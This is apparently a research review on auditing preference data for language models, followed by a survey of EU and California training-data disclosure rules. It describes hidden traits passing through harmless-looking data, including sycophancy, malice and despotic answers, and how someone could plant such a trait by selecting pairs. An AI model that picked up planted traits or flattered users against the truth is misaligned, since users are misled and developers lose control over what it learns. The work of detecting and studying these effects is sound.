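This result is a reason for caution about audits, but it doesn't prove they are useless. The data was for classification, and no one has repeated the experiment with preference pairs. The classifiers were poor, and in three of the eight combinations most methods ended with the same score, which suggests that the classifier had learned almost nothing. In the other five, the correlation rose to 0.50, but the ranking by audit scores still did worse than the ranking by judged quality. Each combination was run only once, and where the paper tested for a difference from the first 64 examples, it found none that was statistically reliable.

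Such a mismatch may occur because filters remove difficult and unusual examples along with faulty ones. Ha Xuan and colleagues recommend reporting audit scores and training results for the same selected data. For a preference dataset, that means retraining the student after every cleaning step, even one that obviously improves the labels. Training can also reveal effects that no reader would find in the text, if the auditor tests for them.

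## Traits carried by labels that look harmless

An auditor can read every pair in a dataset, check the labels, and still miss something a model learns from it. The clearest demonstration is subliminal learning, in which a model's trait passes to another model through training data that shows no readable sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, gives their example, in which numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5.

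A judge has much less control over the data than a teacher that writes every digit, because the judge only chooses between texts that another model wrote.

### A judge that chooses between number sequences

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether such a judge can still pass on a trait. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge:

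1. The student receives a few numbers and writes five continuations. It has no instruction about animals.
2. The judge calculates the probability of each continuation under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). One describes a helpful assistant, and the other adds a love of cats.
3. The continuation that gains most from the cat prompt becomes the chosen response, and the one that gains least becomes the rejected response.
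4. The student trains on the pairs with DPO, or simply imitates the chosen responses.

The gain is a difference of logarithms:

$$\Delta(y) = \log P(y \mid x, s) - \log P(y \mid x, s_0)$$

where $x$ is the request for numbers, $y$ a continuation, $s$ the cat prompt and $s_0$ the neutral one.

Magistrali and colleagues also trained a control model, using a judge without the cat prompt, and a "swapped" model, using the same pairs with the labels reversed. They asked every model in 50 wordings which of five animals was its favourite. The first two columns of figures below give the share of wordings on which a model gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did, so the share would be about 50% if there were no effect. The last column gives the gap between the normal and swapped models on the paper's preference score, which is calculated from the probabilities of the answer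 options.

| Target animal | DPO, judge's labels | DPO, labels reversed | Gap in preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 13.34 |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 13.24 |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 1.36 |

For cats and lions, this is a large effect from very little information, because the normal and swapped models trained on identical texts and only the direction of each label differed. The judge also had some influence through choosing which two of the five continuations entered the dataset.

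The result was weakest for pandas, and Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge had a weaker preference for them to begin with. Imitating the chosen responses did shift the preference towards pandas, but imitation produced small gaps for all three animals, between 1.22 and 2.26.

A second round of training increased the gap for every animal under imitation, for example from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, but reduced it for every animal under DPO, to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas. The paper's summary mentions only the increases.

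The experiment also differs from ordinary labelling, in which a judge sees two responses and picks the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tried a setup closer to this, the transfer mostly failed. The normal model favoured the target more than the swapped model did on 0% of wordings for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had already acquired the preference through training, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

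The 0% figure is odd because it means the swapped model favoured cats on all 50 wordings. The paper's margins of error cover variation between wordings but not between training runs. Two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the judge, so the experiment's extreme percentages, including the successful ones, are weaker evidence than they look.

### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation, the log-linear account. It represents each system prompt, and each prompt with its response, as a long list of numbers (a vector). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives roughly the logarithm of the response's probability:

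$$\log P(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the vector for the system prompt and $\psi(x, y)$ is the vector for the prompt and response. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) reports that vectors of about 10,000 numbers capture most of the structure in real models.

Subtracting the same expression without a system prompt, written $\varnothing$, isolates what the system prompt adds:

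$$\log P(y \mid x, s) - \log P(y \mid x, \varnothing) \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\, \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

The left side is nearly the same as the gain that Magistrali and colleagues used to rank number sequences. If the left side is positive, the response leans slightly towards the trait in the system prompt, whatever its topic. A preference pair leans towards the trait if the chosen response does so more than the rejected one.

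One pair's lean is tiny, but training adds up the leans of all the pairs. Suppose every pair pushes the student 0.01 units towards owls and also pushes it 1 unit at random, either towards owls or away from them. Over 400 pairs, the steady pushes add up to 4 units, while the random ones typically leave a total of about 20 in either direction, so an auditor who examined those pairs would find no pattern. Over 100,000 pairs, the steady pushes add up to 1,000 units and the random ones to only about 316, so the student moves towards owls.

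To test the account, Aden-Ali and colleagues took Tulu 2.5, an existing collection of preference data, and selected the pairs that leaned most towards a given trait. In the animal experiments, they removed every pair that mentioned the animal, but students trained on the remaining pairs still brought it up. Shetty gives the example of a student that was asked about personal budgeting and warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Other students replied in a foreign language after training only on English text, and some answered like a despotic ruler. The selected pairs also passed traits on to students from different model families than the model that had scored the pairs.

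The account rests on two assumptions, which Syla and Li (2026) spell out in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Fine-tuning must leave the response vectors almost unchanged, and different models must have roughly the same vectors. The second assumption would explain why the effect crosses between model families. Given both assumptions, a theorem shows that the trained student changes in a direction correlated with the change the system prompt would have caused. The theorem doesn't establish how strongly the trait will appear, and the Stanford slides leave open whether this structure is the real cause. Syla and Li also suggest that the data amplifies tendencies the student already has, which is more plausible than the data teaching it something new.

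These experiments show that removing every mention of a trait does not necessarily remove the trait. They don't show that ordinary preference data usually carries a hidden trait, because an unselected dataset contains pairs that lean in every direction. A filter that ranks pairs by a model's scores could presumably introduce a lean by accident, and someone could plant one on purpose.

### A judge that scores the student's own text

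In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the effect during reinforcement learning with a judge's scores as the reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the student writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. They used groups of eight answers, and the score was the log probability that the judge gave to the student's text.

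Kim and Choi's test is harder than the one with number pairs. In the number-pair test, Magistrali and colleagues subtracted a neutral judge's scores, which leaves mostly the effect of the cat prompt. Kim and Choi kept the full score, and the part that subtraction would have removed made up at least 96% of their judges' influence.

The experiments covered 48 settings, combining two students (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B), two ways of giving the judge its preference (a system prompt or fine-tuning), two kinds of text (invented words or numbers) and six pairs of animals. The judge was always a version of the student's base model. Students trained in pairs from the same starting point, with one student's judge preferring, for example, sloths and the other's preferring lemurs. The measure of transfer, $S$, is half the difference between the two students' changes, so any change they share cancels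 out. Most settings had at least 16 pairs of runs, so chance differences between runs matter less here.

Kim and Choi excluded two settings because the student broke the format rules too often. They found the trait in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which means about one in twenty of the reported effects may be a false alarm. All 17 shifts were toward the judge's preference, and six came from text that contained only numbers. They did not detect the effect in the other 29 settings, but this does not prove it was absent.

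The shifts were small. An $S$ of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differs between the students by a factor of $e^{2S}$, or about 1.07. The largest shift, 0.082, gives a factor of about 1.18. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in twelve settings. The animal the student named changed in two of them, but neither result is reliable after a correction for the number of tests.

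They have good evidence that the judge's preference caused the shifts. In two settings they had both judges score every text, then removed only the part of the score on which the judges differed. The transfer disappeared, although training changed the student as much as before.

The hidden signal was fairly mundane. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the animal's name in the system prompt biased the judge towards larger or smaller ones. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of this bias in place, and transfer still occurred in three of six settings, compared with five for "love". The student therefore learns, in part, an association with the animal's name rather than an attitude towards the animal. An auditor could detect such a signal from letter counts and average number sizes, but would have to think of measuring them first.

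With judges from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting. They also found none in 16 combinations with larger judges, some from the student's own family. These judges did favour some texts because of their animal, but most of those texts would not have influenced this student. However, the effect did cross between families when Aden-Ali and colleagues used real conversations, so an unrelated judge can't be assumed to be a general safeguard. Unrelated models probably respond much less alike to numbers and invented words than to real conversations.

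Kim and Choi then replaced the judge's preference for animals with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 training steps, they detected a shift in six of twelve settings, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The student's implied choice, for example between rude and polite answers, never moved more than one percentage point in the judge's direction.

Before training, they had measured whether each judge's scores favoured text that would move the student towards the trait. The three settings with the weakest match never showed transfer, and in the other nine the student began to shift in the predicted direction. The measurement is therefore useful for screening judges, but it doesn't reliably predict where training will end, because two of those nine later reversed.

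### Sycophancy from ordinary pairs

A much larger effect came from a real training recipe in which nobody had biased a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all its models had answered correctly, followed by one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?". The non-reasoning 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% afterwards.

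Nearly half of its preference data consists of the strong and weak pairs from the two Qwen models. Training on those pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. Training on the same texts with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. The judged pairs, which came from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

The larger of the two Qwen models gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on responses from different pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This is another drawback of basing labels on which model wrote each response, because any difference between the two generators' habits then points the same way in every pair.

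The pairs show almost nothing of this. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In these 11, both responses make the correction, and the chosen one is simply better written.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a less direct route, in which labellers favour agreement over accuracy and training then amplifies that bias. Blank and colleagues checked for this bias by having Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response agreed with the user. Agreement was slightly more common among rejected responses (6.41%) than among chosen ones (5.93%). When only one of the two responses accepted a false claim by the user, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. Someone running an ordinary audit would have concluded that these labels discourage sycophancy.

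Filtering didn't help either. One method looks for the pairs responsible by comparing the change in a model's internal activity during DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair. Discarding 30,000 pairs this way had previously removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but here discarding 60,000 made little difference. Students trained on the pairs that leaned most towards sycophancy, selected as in the log-linear account, were at best slightly more sycophantic than those trained on random pairs. About 75,000 random strong and weak pairs were enough to make the student as sycophantic as the full dataset did, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data without reducing the sycophancy.

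It is less certain that the signal is hidden. Larger models in the study tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio between two generators' sycophancy rates also reflects the gap in their abilities. Six of the eleven objections contain an order, such as to try again or to acknowledge the mistake. A student might give in because it had learned from better responses to follow instructions more readily, and a reader could see that lesson in the pairs. The experiment with reversed labels fits both this explanation and a hidden signal.

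Either way, Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy, which is easiest when a judge compares responses from a large pool of models. The official Tülu 3 data came from such a pool, and training on it slightly lowered the student's rate of sycophancy. When the researchers rewrote its responses with the two Qwen models, training on the new data more than doubled the rate. Changing the training algorithm is less promising, since six other methods that learn from the contrast between responses did as badly as DPO or worse, though training only to imitate the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much. The study tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on factual multiple-choice questions.

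### Recovering a hidden trait as text

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) try to put a dataset's hidden trait into words. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would have the same effect on a model as training on the dataset.

The reasoning is simplest for text from a teacher with a secret system prompt, $s^*$. If the same model reads that text under another system prompt, $s$, its average loss is

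$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big]$$

where $H$ is the randomness in the teacher's own writing, which no choice of $s$ can change. The second term, averaged over the requests, is never negative, and it is zero when $s = s^*$. No prompt can therefore fit the data better than the one that produced it. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE searches for a good one:

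1. Freeze the model and put 128 adjustable vectors where its system prompt would go. Adjust them until the dataset becomes as probable as possible.
2. Ask the model to state its system prompt. It answers in words, as though the vectors were text.
3. Build the final description one sentence at a time. In each round, generate 64 possible continuations, measure how well each version fits 256 training examples, and keep the best four.
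4. After 12 rounds, return the version that fits best.

Hu and colleagues tested this on number sequences from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five attempts for each animal. SALVE identified the correct animal in 18 of the 20 attempts. When they gave the recovered prompts to a fresh model, it chose the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 4% with no system prompt and 98% with the original prompt.

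Seven other search methods never named the animal. One had a separate language model read examples and propose prompts. For the cat data it suggested "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which is about what a human reader would conclude. An older method that also has the model describe the vectors in words succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, so most of the success comes from that step rather than from the sentence-by-sentence search.

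SALVE also detected the trait in data that had failed to change a student. Llama models barely responded to such numbers under the usual training method, LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. They did respond when Hu and colleagues lengthened the system prompt with random tokens, or trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors. Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but with enough data it also appears when training adjusts all of a model's weights. Training one small student and finding no change is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

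For preference data, SALVE minimises the DPO loss instead. Hu and colleagues used a model to select 25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5 that leaned towards sycophancy and another 25,000 that leaned towards malice. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models, four of them unrelated to the model that selected the pairs. They then gave each recovered prompt, but not the trait, to a language model, which generated five guesses about how training might change behaviour. A second model checked whether any guess was right.

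For almost every model, at least one of the three attempts recovered a prompt that usually led to a correct guess of the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the recovered prompts were nearly always generic and the guesses nearly always wrong. This control tests whether the method finds malice in every dataset, which would make it useless.

The recovered text still needs careful reading. One prompt correctly included a promise to give only compliments, but it also contained a claim, unrelated to the data, that its author was "very judgmental about carbs". Prompts from Qwen drifted into Chinese. An auditor who doesn't already know the trait can't tell which of three attempts to believe, and would have to test each suggestion on a trained student.

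Hu and colleagues used only datasets built to contain a hidden trait, and they acknowledge that a single prompt may describe only a dataset's strongest effect. In ordinary preference data, that effect is presumably to make answers more helpful. Nobody has yet shown that SALVE can also find a weaker effect in that data, such as Olmo's sycophancy.

### What this means for a real dataset

The experiments with judges do not yet closely match normal practice. The students had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers gave the judges their preferences on purpose, and the successful tests used the judges' probabilities instead of their written verdicts. Cloud and colleagues call favourite animals a simplistic kind of trait, according to Nature Asia. None of these studies shows an ordinary judge passing on an accidental preference by picking the better of two chat answers.

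The Olmo result, by contrast, came from real data and a real training recipe, and the change was large, but its cause is less clear. For now, developers have more reason to worry about differences between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses than about a judge's hidden preferences.

Developers can easily check for those differences by testing candidate generators for sycophancy, harmful compliance and other unwanted habits before using them, and can then avoid pairing two models that differ widely. Running the same tests on the student before and after preference training will show whether a habit has grown, even if no pair mentions it. If one has, training a small copy on the same pairs with the labels reversed helps to locate the cause. A habit that grows with the original labels and shrinks with the reversed ones, as Olmo's did, comes from the contrast between the responses,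 and deleting a few bad examples is unlikely to remove it. Reversing labels and running SALVE require access to the pairs, but the before-and-after tests need only the two versions of the model.

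## What developers disclose about closed datasets

To trace a model's hidden habit to its source, an auditor needs the preference pairs, or at least a copy of the model from before preference training. Outsiders have neither for the most widely used chat models, whose training datasets are closed, meaning that outsiders cannot read them. Anyone who wants to judge this data has to rely on what the developer publishes, either by choice or because a law requires it.

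### What an outsider would need

The faults in open datasets suggest what to ask for:

- the judge's model and version, because position bias and a weakness for elaborate answers differ widely between models
- the judge's exact instructions, including any rubric
- the share of labels that came from people, and what those people had to do
- how often the judge agreed with people on a random sample, and how often its verdict changed when the responses swapped places
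- the filters, and whether they treated chosen and rejected responses differently
- the generators on each side of the pairs, because a difference in their habits can pass to the student
- a random sample of a few hundred pairs

A developer could supply all of this without releasing the full dataset. Ai2 publishes all of Olmo's preference pairs, but people didn't label them.

Human comparisons are much harder to find. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, though in the slides for *Lecture 8* of his course he says "very few" do. In both places his best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which belong to its open Nemotron models.

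Companies normally keep their instructions to human labellers private, according to Lambert. OpenAI was an early exception, releasing the full guidelines for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They included pages of advice on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The document later disappeared from its original location, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

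### What the EU asks about synthetic data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including large chat models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and guidance.

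The form covers every stage of training, including alignment. Its section on synthetic data gives "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as an example, so a judge model's verdicts appear to belong there. Providers must report whether they used synthetic data and what type. They must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and give some information about any other models that did, including their own unreleased ones. Datasets that people labelled for the provider go in a separate section for other sources, which requires only a short description.

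This leaves out most of the list above. The form has no field for a model's role, so a model that wrote a million responses could be listed in the same way as a model that ranked them. It also has no field for the judge's instructions or its agreement with people. The European Commission also says that providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data, so they can keep the ratio of human to AI labels private.

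Providers don't have to report models that only clean or enrich data, for example by adding metadata. A developer could argue that a preference label on two existing responses is metadata. The explicit mention of AI feedback suggests that models producing these labels should be reported, but the guidance doesn't discuss preference labels on their own.

A public preference dataset could also go unnamed, because providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that they used. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion. UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses come to about 77 million tokens if they average 300 tokens each, so the dataset would have to be almost 4,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

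Some of these gaps exist because the Commission designed the form largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Copyright holders have little use for a judge's error rate, although the Commission hopes that researchers will also use the summaries to examine a model's limitations.

### What three companies filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data. OpenAI says that specialised internal and third-party models, which it does not name, may also have written examples for instruction following, coding, safety and other purposes. The summary does not mention judges, rankings or preference pairs. Its account of human work mentions vendors, and professionals who created examples of real office tasks, but not people who compare answers.

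Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 23 July, mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". The form calls for the names of the models that generated synthetic data, but Anthropic gives only their types: speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It adds that some synthetic data came from its own unreleased models. A reader can't tell from this whether people or models ranked the responses.

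Anthropic lists only "acquired physical texts" under other sources, the place for human-labelled data. This doesn't prove that it left something out, because a provider may report a dataset that fits several categories under just one, and Anthropic lists private third-party datasets and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback elsewhere in the summary.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven related models. Google reports using "human-preference data" in post-training, which suggests that people made some of the comparisons. It also used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data, and says it "may" have used internal models. Because the Gemini 3 family both generated synthetic data and was trained on it, readers can't tell which model supplied data for which.

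| What an outsider needs | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of preference data | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, from people |
| Generators | Three named, others unnamed | Types of model only | Gemini 3 family, possibly internal models |
| Judge and its instructions | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Share of human labels | Not given | Not given | Not given |
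| Agreement with people | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Filters | General quality and safety filtering | General filtering of illegal content | Deduplication, general quality and safety filtering |
| Sample pairs | None | None | None |

Model cards, the documents that developers publish when they release a model, describe training data in similarly broad terms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the training data was a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions "quality filtering" to make the data more reliable. That phrase could cover anything from deleting broken text to having a judge rank every response.

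Before the 2026 summaries appeared, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the brief passages in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 fell far short of the detail the form requires. The new summaries give much more detail about web crawlers and copyright, but they add little about preference data beyond the names of some generators and confirmation from two of the three companies that they used such data.

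### How complete the filings are

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, score each summary on up to 242 points, 28 of them about synthetic data and other sources, and use the results to give separate grades for transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found four summaries from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

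Phi-4's document scored 9% for transparency on synthetic data and other sources, while three of the other four documents scored 100%. The method assesses whether the developer's answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, not the data itself. It skips questions that don't apply, so a developer that truthfully reports using no synthetic data can also score 100%.

The number of summaries grew quickly once enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the method's developers work, criticised vague language such as "may use" and found similar problems in providers' descriptions of synthetic data. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries. It also had 46 models that the lab believes need a summary but for which it found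 none.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

The list also shows a gap in OpenAI's filing. Providers should link to any existing summaries of the models that generated their synthetic data, so that readers can trace its origins. OpenAI lists "GPT-5.6" without a link or a specific version. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra, so readers may be unable to trace the data further.

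Anyone can download Olmo's preference pairs, but Olmo is not among the graded summaries or the missing ones. A developer's openness about its data is a separate question from how well it fills in the form.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went to providers on 24 August. Stricter enforcement could force Anthropic to name its generators, but it could not force anyone to publish how well a judge agrees with people, because the form has no question about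 this.

### What California asks

California's law is broader in some ways but requires even less disclosure about synthetic data. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) in September 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence* lists it as in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that the public in California can use to post documentation about their training data.

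PlainStamp's compliance guide, *California AB 2013*, lists what the documentation must cover, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, the types of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. A developer can give the same "yes" to the last item for a model that learned from a few thousand synthetic mathematics problems and for one whose preference labels all came from a judge.

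According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the bill's main sponsor wanted to help consumers decide whether to trust an AI system. For preference data, consumers would need to know what the labels reward, which a yes-or-no disclosure doesn't show.

Unlike the EU's form, California's AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes this and warns that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets could violate the US Constitution. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that xAI also calls the law too vague because it leaves terms such as "high-level", "datasets" and "data point" undefined.

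OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the law. Legal commentators cited in the article take this as a sign that companies can do so without revealing sensitive details. That weakens xAI's complaint, but it also suggests that the disclosures contain little that would help anyone assess the data.

### The transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored developers on openness since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though changes in the questions and in the set of companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data behind their models.

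Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on "upstream" matters, which concern how they build their models. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points there as the other nine, a wider gap than in the index's other areas. This may be because business customers are better placed than consumers to demand answers before they buy.

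These scores are about a year old and cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). They predate the EU filings and would probably be somewhat higher now.

The index can also award a point for a limited disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned a point for telling users, through links to its privacy policy, whether it trains on their data, but it did not disclose which sources of user data it had trained on. The index measures whether a company has published something on each subject, so a company could score well while using a poor judge.

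### Why developers keep the data private

Preference data costs a lot to collect. Lambert puts the price of a fairly small contract for human data at about $500,000, and teams often throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. A competitor that obtained the finished pairs and instructions would save both the money and the trial and error.

According to Lambert, the default fine print in vendors' contracts often prohibits developers from releasing the data they buy. A developer that later decides to publish its dataset may therefore have to renegotiate.

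Privacy is a stronger reason to keep a dataset closed. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain personal information. OpenAI says that it filters training data to reduce personal information, but this does not necessarily make a conversation safe to publish. A medical history or a description of a workplace may identify someone even if the text contains no name.

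Safety data can be misused, because pairs that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests may contain a dangerous answer on the rejected side. Anyone who obtained the pairs could also swap the labels and train a model to prefer those answers. A developer that used another company's model to write or rank responses may also be bound by terms that limit how it uses and shares the outputs. If it broke those terms, it has a reason not to name the model.

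These are good reasons to withhold the text of many pairs, but much weaker reasons to withhold summary figures. A judge's rate of agreement with people contains no personal information or dangerous instructions, and publishing it would do little to help a rival copy the dataset. The judge's prompt and the mix of human and AI labels are more commercially sensitive, but a developer could show them to an auditor in confidence.

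### Doubtful human labels

A developer may not know for certain which of its labels came from people. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Their work includes rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers, and they are not allowed to use AI for it. Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for doing so, and another shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said it bans language models in this work and removes people once it confirms they have used one.

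The practice is hard to detect. Reviewers are instructed to judge the overall pattern rather than use AI detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and work finished suspiciously fast. The first two signs appear only in written feedback. If a contractor pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the result is a single click, and only its timing might look odd.

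Undisclosed AI labels can also make a judge look better than it is, because they make the human check on it less independent. Suppose people who do their own work agree with the judge on 75% of pairs, and a chatbot agrees with it on 90%. If a fifth of the "human" labels come from the chatbot, the measured agreement rises to 78%.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If careful labellers are right 85% of the time, and one label in ten is a random pick, accuracy falls to 81.5%. If that tenth comes instead from people who try to choose the worse answer and succeed 85% of the time, accuracy falls to 78%.

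This evidence comes from a handful of anonymous contractors and can't show how common either practice is. One spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to turn into a rate. The accounts also don't show that AI assistance always makes labels worse, and it was part of the best-performing protocol in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment. But the buyer pays for an independent human judgement and may record a chatbot's verdict as one. For an outsider, Google's phrase "human-preference data" is therefore only as reliable as the supplier's checks.

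### Whether a bad judge would show

A developer could have made these disclosures without revealing UltraFeedback's scoring fault. If the EU's form had existed at the time, a developer using that data could have reported synthetic text from GPT-4 and other models. Under California's law, it could have confirmed that it used synthetic data. Both statements would have been true before and after the fault was repaired.

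The filings would not reveal the other faults either. They would be identical whether a judge reversed half its verdicts or almost none when the answers swapped places. They also would not show that every chosen response came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected one, unless the developer reported which model wrote each response.

The filings do have one practical use, which is to help outsiders choose evaluators. GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so an outsider who grades Astra should avoid all three because of preference leakage. Choosing an evaluator from another company may not be enough, because OpenAI's filing also mentions third-party models without naming them.

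Developers would reveal much more by naming the judge and publishing its prompt, provided that the judge is a model outsiders can use and not an unreleased internal one. Outsiders could show the judge 500 of their own pairs in both orders and count how often its preference changes, which would cost about $10 at roughly one cent a verdict. They could also have it compare short and elaborate versions of the same answer. Because biases depend on the task, the results would be only a rough guide to the judge's errors on the developer's own data.

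If a developer published how often people agreed with the model's labels, the figure would be based on the real data, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of sample and the people who labelled it. The figure would be most useful if the developer also reported separate results for each kind of prompt and how often people agreed with each other, and released a random sample of pairs for others to relabel.

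Without any of this, outsiders can still compare a model's behaviour with its developer's published aims, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Lambert calls the steps from such a specification to the data, and from the data to behaviour, largely unaudited. If a model flatters its users against the specification's intent, the judge may have rewarded flattery, the labellers' instructions may have been unclear, or a later stage of training may have caused it. Outsiders can't tell which from the published documents.

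## Testing a closed dataset without publishing it

A developer can let outsiders test a closed dataset without publishing it. Anyone can already query the finished model. The developer can also give an auditor the model's token probabilities or weights, or show the auditor the preference pairs under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor with more access can answer more questions, but the developer has to expose more of what it wants to protect.

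### Working back from the model's behaviour

An auditor who can only query a chat model can still test it for habits that faulty preference data can cause. For example, the auditor can use Blank and colleagues' test for sycophancy, or ask questions with one-line answers and measure how much extra text the model adds.

These tests can measure a habit well, but they don't identify its cause, because different faults in the data or a later stage of training can produce the same behaviour. Blank and colleagues had to retrain models on Olmo's preference pairs to trace its sycophancy to that data.

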